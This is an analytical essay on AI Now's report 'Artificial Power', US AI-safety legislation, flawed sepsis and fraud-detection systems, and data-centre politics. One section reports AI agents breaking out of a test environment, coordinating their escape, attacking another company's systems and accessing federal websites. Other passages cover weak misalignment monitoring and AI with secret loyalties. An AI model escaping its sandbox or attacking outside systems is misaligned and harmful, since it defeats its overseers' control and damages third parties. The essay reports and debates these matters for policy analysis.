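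AI researchers also have more varied worries than the headlines suggest. Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" Their answers were very different from the warnings about long-term existential threats. This supports AI Now's argument, though someone can name another worry first and still take extinction seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That justifies giving some attention to extinction, but it doesn't settle how a legislature should divide its time.

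### Safety by agreement

AI Now's claim that most safety work has been voluntary is better supported. Britain and the United States set up AI Safety Institutes after the 2023 summit to test advanced models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later worked with Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. AI Now concludes that companies persuaded the government to regulate AI "in lockstep with" the industry.

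The institutes weren't regulators, however. No law obliged companies to let them examine models before release, so they had to ask. This is a reasonable defence of the institutes, but it also confirms AI Now's complaint, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Governments can lose interest too. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

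On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026) explains in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. This is a strong example of the corporate power AI Now criticizes. But the companies and the president chose this arrangement, while many safety advocates had spent two years trying to get binding laws, most famously in California.

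### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred million billion billion). The computing figure comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version. The bill covered a developer who adapted someone else's model only after the developer had spent $10 million on the adaptation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, mass-casualty events and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

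AI Now's summary of SB 1047, "baseline documentation and review requirements", understates what the bill would have required. Under the final version, developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models from theft, and be able to shut them down. They would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and they couldn't have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of it. They would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees raise concerns without retaliation. The state's attorney general could have sued developers. AI Now also leaves out CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill proposed for researchers and start-ups, which would have given them an alternative to renting from the largest companies.

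The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and the economic inequality group Economic Security California. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and so did Musk. In *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point* (2024), Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice dismissed the claim that the bill would damage innovation. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter in support, according to an encyclopedia entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

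OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill. OpenAI said that it might slow progress and that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about California's innovation economy, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill ill-informed. Some programmers feared that legal liability would stop companies such as Meta from releasing models for anyone to download. Others suspected that rules would protect the largest companies from competition. Fortune (2024) connects this suspicion with Altman's May 2023 plea to Congress for regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with Meta's and Google's opposition to the bill.

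AI Now says that Anthropic first came out against the bill, but Anthropic had offered in July to support it if Wiener amended it, and he made some of the changes. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this". AI Now is right to call this endorsement hedged, and it is weak for a company founded on the belief that AI could be catastrophic.

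Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. AI Now attributes the veto to immense pressure. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. AI Now might agree with part of that, since it wants rules for ordinary AI in workplaces and public services.

The story of SB 1047 supports AI Now's charge against the companies. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a bill that would have regulated it. But the story is also strong evidence against the charge that x-risk warnings serve the industry. SB 1047 was the most serious attempt yet to turn those warnings into American law, and much of the industry fought it. If fear of catastrophe helped sell AI, OpenAI and Meta should have welcomed a law that officially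 recognized their products as powerful enough to be dangerous. AI Now mentions that Republicans went on to target groups that wanted similar laws, but it doesn't reconsider whether those groups were on the industry's side.

### The laws that passed

A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed a weaker California law, SB 53. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the same computing threshold. They must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. This time Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

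New York's RAISE Act became weaker in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Fear of catastrophe can therefore produce binding law, and the industry can accept that law once legislators have removed the most demanding parts. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue. The states still did more than Congress. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a moral duty to protect people if Congress won't, using AI Now's own theme to defend safety legislation.

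### Safety researchers on concentrated power

*Artificial Power* presents existential risk as a distraction from corporate power, but some safety researchers had already made concentrated power a central part of existential risk. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published two months before AI Now's report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, while AI that does their work may not refuse. The paper warns about AI built to be loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties that its users can't detect, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Its proposed remedies include outside audits for hidden loyalties, limits on what AI will do for any leader, and wider access to powerful models.

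Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles one by one, a government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. People could permanently lose control of their institutions without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. The data-centre tax breaks that AI Now describes could almost serve as an early example.

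Both papers assume that AI will become far more capable, an assumption that AI Now's argument about market power doesn't need. Neither shows that concentrated power was a priority for the people advising governments in 2023. But the papers do establish that a person can fear existential risk *because* of concentrated power, and *Artificial Power* doesn't account for that position.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

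Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), then said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

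Resignations like these count against the theory that extinction warnings are marketing. Coxon accused the companies and called for people to trust them less. Amodei's essay, which came days later, deserves more suspicion because he was still running one of them.

AI Now answered by co-hosting a People's AI Assembly in New York on 19 October with the media organisation More Perfect Union. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Coda Story's *Who will get to define the danger?* describes a crowd spilling onto the balconies and cheering Lina Khan, the former head of the FTC. AI Now also answered through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who was among ten experts in WIRED's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* in November. In AI Now's summary, she distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established field of risk assessment.

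Khlaaf's objection is more technical than the one in *Artificial Power*. Khlaaf designs safety-critical systems for infrastructure such as power grids and nuclear plants, where engineers have to show that a particular system is safe for a particular use. *The AI Safety Circus*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Kill featuring Khlaaf, accuses AI companies of reducing this expertise to "safety benchmarks", whose results are meaningless at best and at worst prove that the models aren't safe. A hospital, for example, needs to know how often a model recommends a dangerous dose to its nurses, which it can't learn from a good score on a general test.

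Many people who fear extinction would agree. Anthropic's policy proposals, as Parra-Orlandoni describes them, start from catastrophes such as loss of control and call for testing, disclosure, independent evaluation and enforcement. Tech Policy Press published a proposal to treat AI safety as a branch of systems safety, with outside bodies that audit models and try to reproduce companies' claims. The proposal accepts existential risk as a legitimate subject but argues that extinction by superintelligence shouldn't dominate policy. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes much the same position.

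### Whether AI could escape control

The two sides still disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. Millar reports that in July 2026 OpenAI admitted its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of two federal agencies. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, blamed AI companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice. Someone worried about loss of control would find it most striking that the agents coordinated to get out at all.

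Both can be right. OpenAI should have built a better enclosure, and could have done so with ordinary security engineering. But an AI agent may look for ways around the safety system, which a valve in a nuclear plant doesn't do. Security engineers are used to human attackers who do this, so Khlaaf's methods aren't obsolete, but it is much less clear that they would work against a system better at finding weaknesses than the people who built its defences.

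Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios also quotes Hinton, who puts the danger at 10 to 20 percent but says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Khlaaf is therefore right that the estimates, including Hubinger's, lack the support an engineer would demand, but an estimate close to zero lacks it too.

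METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came closest to providing the kind of outside check that both camps want. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

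Outsiders who relied on the published report would have missed that, which strongly supports AI Now's view that companies shouldn't decide what the public sees. METR's reason for thinking the risk low is less favorable to AI Now's case. METR attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and only slightly to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so its assessment becomes less reassuring as the models improve.

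## The proposed remedies and what has happened to them

AI Now wants to take decisions about AI away from the companies that sell it, and justifies this by citing the record of systems already in use. In the third chapter of *Artificial Power*, it reviews AI in schools, farms, hospitals, immigration and welfare offices, and concludes that the benefits are "overstated and underproven". There is enough evidence for an outsider to check two of its cases, a hospital alarm and a fraud detector.

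### A sepsis alarm and a fraud detector

Epic, which sells electronic medical records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. According to the AI Now Institute, Epic advertised the tool as accurate 80 percent of the time, hundreds of hospitals adopted it without checking this, and University of Michigan researchers later found it accurate only 63 percent of the time.

Both percentages are "area under the curve" scores, not shares of correct answers. They give the chance that the model assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues reported 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had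 reported between 0.76 and 0.83, partly because it defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset from when doctors began to act.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and raised alarms in 6,971 stays. By those figures, it was right about roughly 80 percent of stays, but a model that never raised an alarm would have been right about 93 percent. For a doctor, it matters more that the tool missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that only about one alarm in eight was real. AI Now misread the number, though the tool is still a good example of one that works badly.

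Michigan's fraud detector was worse than AI Now's summary suggests. AI Now writes that the state spent $47 million on it and accused more than sixty thousand residents, and that 70 percent of the detector's findings were wrong. That percentage matches a state review that the broadcaster WKAR (2017) reported, but an earlier review of some of the cases found an error rate of 93 percent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

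The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) breaks down the 62,784 figure, which counts cases; some people had more than one. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and the state reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings. The computer had referred the other 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the state reversed 44 percent of those findings.

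In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Calling them frauds still did serious harm, because the state imposed penalties and took money from their wages and tax refunds. The 44 percent should also worry governments that promise to keep "a human in the loop", because Michigan had humans involved in more than a third of these cases and they still let thousands of false accusations through.

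### What old failures tell us about new models

Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that adds up weighted risk factors, and Michigan's system applied fixed rules, so neither had much in common with a chatbot. AI Now nevertheless writes that AI tools "have not improved in their capabilities" and that the flaws of large models make the tools even worse.

Epic's own sepsis prediction model is a counterexample. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But it still raised many false alarms. When set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, it was right about only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged.

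More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after Singh's team showed how poorly it performed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that its results vary enormously between hospitals, so one hospital can't rely on another's test. Better technology didn't solve this problem, because nobody required hospitals to check what they were using. AI Now's remedies address that failure, and they don't depend on the claim that AI never improves.

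Evidence on language models in clinics is mixed. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model while they treated 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 percent of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers found no sign that the model caused harm.

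An earlier review of 1,469 Kenyan records, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found that the model's guidance matched local guidelines 99 percent of the time. The model also gave actively harmful advice in 7.8 percent of encounters, and clinicians fully removed a risk from their own notes in 8 percent. These results support AI Now's view that developers haven't proved the benefits. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how much newer ones would help.

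### The roadmap

AI Now proposes a five-part roadmap that starts with people's bills and wages. It thinks most people don't yet see the AI industry as working against them, partly because the best-known warnings are about extinction or technical measures of bias. It recommends campaigning on things people already resent, such as data centres, prices and wages set with personal data, and the cuts to public services by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

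The roadmap gives workers a large role because they see the tools fail first. Nurses at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente stopped the rollout of another Epic product, which underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. In Pennsylvania, a union negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state government's use of generative AI. This part of the roadmap has the best evidence behind it, since unions have already won these concessions. But AI Now admits that hardly anyone in the technology industry belongs to a union.

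AI Now also wants campaigners in different fields to work together. For example, a limit on workplace surveillance protects privacy and denies employers the data they might use to automate the job. The roadmap ends with a call for publicly funded innovation without AI at its centre. Most of the detailed policy is in the remaining part, the "zero-trust" agenda.

### The zero-trust agenda

AI Now first proposed the agenda in 2023 with two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Accountable Tech. They wanted to require companies to prove, at every stage from training to use, that their systems work as claimed and do no harm.

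AI Now would ban some uses of AI however well the systems worked. Companies couldn't use AI to detect emotions, rank people by their social behaviour or deny health insurance claims, and they couldn't use surveillance data to set prices or wages. Public schools couldn't replace teachers with AI. AI Now prefers bright-line rules like these to audits and risk assessments, which it says have tended to strengthen the industry's leaders. Audits and risk assessments also need a capable regulator, and in January 2025 only two federal agencies were known to have the staff to investigate AI themselves. Both teams have since shrunk. An inspector enforcing a ban on setting wages with surveillance data only has to show that a company used the data that way, without judging how well it managed the risk.

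Some of these bright-line rules are less clear than they look. If software recommends refusing a claim and a doctor approves the refusal in a few seconds, it's unclear whether AI denied it. A ban on decisions made by computer alone wouldn't have covered the Michigan cases that went to an investigator.

For permitted uses, AI Now would put duties on everyone in the supply chain. Developers would publish details of their training data and tell customers about risks they couldn't fix. People affected by a system would have a say in whether anyone used it at all. Power grids, nuclear facilities and armed forces couldn't use general-purpose models until the models passed traditional safety-engineering tests. Companies would also have to submit to independent testing, so AI Now does accept audits if the law requires them and the company doesn't run them. METR's review of Anthropic was a voluntary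 version of such testing.

Under one proposed remedy, a company that trained a model on illegally obtained data would have to delete the model as well as the data. The FTC has already used this remedy, including against the photo app Everalbum. Making OpenAI delete its main model because of part of its training data would be a much bigger step. A court might well refuse to order it, so the threat is weakest against the companies AI Now most wants to restrain.

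The agenda's most drastic proposal is structural separation, which would bar a company from owning businesses at two levels of the market. Cloud companies couldn't sell their own AI models, so Google would have to choose between its cloud business and Gemini. Chip designers couldn't invest in AI developers. AI Now also suggests banning the largest cloud companies from investing in competitive AI developers, an idea the Justice Department proposed in its search case against Google and later revised. Such a ban would have stopped Google and Amazon from gaining influence over Anthropic, but it would also have denied Anthropic much of the money it used to become a serious competitor.

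AI Now proposes stopping new large data centres until states have protected ratepayers and local communities. Operators would have to report their water and energy use every quarter, sign long contracts with minimum payments, and meet their new demand with new renewable power on the same grid.

### Why AI Now distrusts "public AI"

Governments could counter the power of a few AI companies by building their own computing resources. AI Now's main example of how this goes wrong is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme to give researchers computing power and data.

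AI Now traces NAIRR to a 2021 report by a national commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission warned that consolidation in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness, and it wanted to use public resources to bring more participants into the field. But the largest technology companies controlled most of the advanced computing, so the original plan relied on contracts with licensed cloud providers and would have given these companies public money meant to reduce dependence on them.

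When the National Science Foundation launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024, companies donated some of the resources. Amazon's cloud business supported at least twenty research projects, OpenAI pledged $1 million in credits, and Nvidia offered $24 million of computing, some of it in data centres belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Biden administration later presented NAIRR as a way to stay ahead of China.

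AI Now acknowledges that the pilot helped more than three hundred researchers, many of whom might not otherwise have had the computing power. It objects that the government ignored research that needs less computing. The example gives some grounds for criticism, but not for distrusting public AI in general. A state that owns its machines doesn't have to rent them from Amazon, and AI Now sees some promise in New York's Empire AI, a $400 million computing project shared by seven research institutions.

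### The price of saying no

AI Now wants to reject "the current paradigm of large-scale AI" because it argues that building on it will always strengthen the largest companies. Little would be lost if large models were as shallow as AI Now thought in 2025, but after the mathematical proofs of 2026, rejecting them could mean giving up a great deal of scientific work or leaving it to countries that don't reject them.

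AI Now's discussion of cancer research suggests a compromise in which society keeps the models and regulates their owners. AI Now calls AI's ability to help "indisputable", but denies that this requires the largest companies to grow without restraint. This position is reasonable and compatible with most of the zero-trust agenda, but it isn't a rejection of large-scale AI.

Another objection comes from the "abundance" movement, named after a 2025 book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who argue that America has made it too hard to build homes, clean energy and infrastructure. Their argument would support building more power plants and transmission lines to meet demand from data centres without raising everyone's bills. AI Now rejects both fossil fuels and new nuclear power for data centres, which makes adding that supply much harder.

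A halt to data centre construction could help Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because they already own large data centres and a new competitor would need to build them. AI Now could correctly reply that a pause gives communities bargaining power they lose once construction starts, but by that reasoning the pause should end when they have a good agreement.

AI Now's use of national security is also awkward. It complains that industry invokes security to avoid oversight, as opponents of a Virginia bill on data-centre transparency did to defeat it, but then recommends using security arguments *for* oversight. It has good evidence for those arguments. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at hospitals and airports around the world, which shows the danger of everyone depending on the same few suppliers. But AI Now also warns that national security interests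 often conflict with the public's. Campaigners who persuade officials to treat AI as a security matter may find that those officials want more secrecy and a larger military programme.

### How people received the report

Brennan and colleagues say about fifty people contributed to *Artificial Power* or gave feedback on it. They include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Timnit Gebru, AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker, organisers from unions and local campaigns, and Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute. Strait's involvement suggests that AI Now is closer to government safety work than the report's rhetoric implies.

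The list also makes independent responses to the report harder to find. It includes Alix Dunn, who hosts Computer Says Maybe, the podcast on which Kak and Myers West explained the report. The Social Science Research Council and the Digital Government Hub listed *Artificial Power* with summaries but no assessment.

No named author appears to have published a full critical review of "Artificial Power". The closest is a criticism of the wider left by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House. Quoted in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he argues that many on the left can't accept AI as world-changing because they need to see the technology industry as "vapid and superficial". This applies to AI Now's remarks about shallow models but doesn't address its argument about corporate power.

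### Congress and the courts

The first dispute after publication was over the states' right to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Kak testified against the ban. On 1 July, four weeks after *Artificial Power* came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed it, and there is no sign that the report changed the result.

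In December 2025, President Trump tried another way to block state AI laws. He issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a judge struck them down.

AI Now hoped that technology companies would be broken up, but judges in two 2025 cases did not order it. In September Judge Amit Mehta, who had found Google's search monopoly illegal, declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Instead, he barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He chose these milder remedies partly because AI chatbots had begun to offer real competition. In November Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta, which had bought Instagram and WhatsApp, still held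 a monopoly in social networking.

Both judges saw a market that was changing quickly, while AI Now saw the same companies extending their power into a new market. The rulings don't settle which view of AI is right, because neither case was about the market for AI models or cloud computing. But they make it unlikely that existing antitrust law will produce structural separation, so AI Now would probably need Congress to pass a new law.

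The FTC has come closer to meeting AI Now's demand that agencies start by enforcing existing laws. CBS News reported that the FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer-protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

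A subpoena isn't a finding of guilt, and nothing links the inquiry to AI Now. The inquiry also shows a problem with the zero-trust agenda, which is based on distrust of companies but depends on a government people can trust. AI Now describes the Trump administration as serving technology owners. An investigation by that administration might protect consumers or punish companies that had fallen out of favour.

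### Data centres at the ballot box

AI Now predicted in 2025 that data centres would provoke opposition in both parties and among rural voters. That prediction has held up much better than its predictions about the technology. Local campaigns were already under way, as its own examples from Georgia, Indiana and Virginia show, so AI Now was describing a movement it hadn't started.

By September 2026, politicians in New York were competing to oppose data centres. *How attacking data centers became smart politics for the left and right* (Vielkind, 2026) describes an advertisement in which the Republican congressman Mike Lawler attacked a Democratic challenger, Cait Conley, for saying "we need data centers". Conley replied that several data centres had come to the district since Lawler was elected. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) argues that the issue could help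 Democrats unite rural and urban voters.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act in 2026. Governor Hochul then imposed a one-year moratorium on large data centres by executive order, making New York the first state to have one, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*. The act would expand the moratorium and write it into law. When asked on stage at October's People's AI Assembly, Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, promised to press Hochul to sign the act. He also argued there, according to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, that AI's rapid rollout isn't inevitable, which is the central theme of *Artificial Power*.

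After the November midterms, according to the AI Now Institute, one of its fellows joined a discussion headlined "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy", and another appeared on a podcast about priorities for "the New Democratic Congress". The election result can't establish the first headline's claim. Candidates from both parties had campaigned against data centres, so we can't tell from one party's victory how much the issue moved voters, many of whom were probably thinking about something else.

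In early December the New York bill was on its way to Hochul, and many upstate residents and environmental groups were urging her to sign it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Hochul had negotiated a weaker version of the RAISE Act before signing it a year earlier, and she could try to do the same with this bill.
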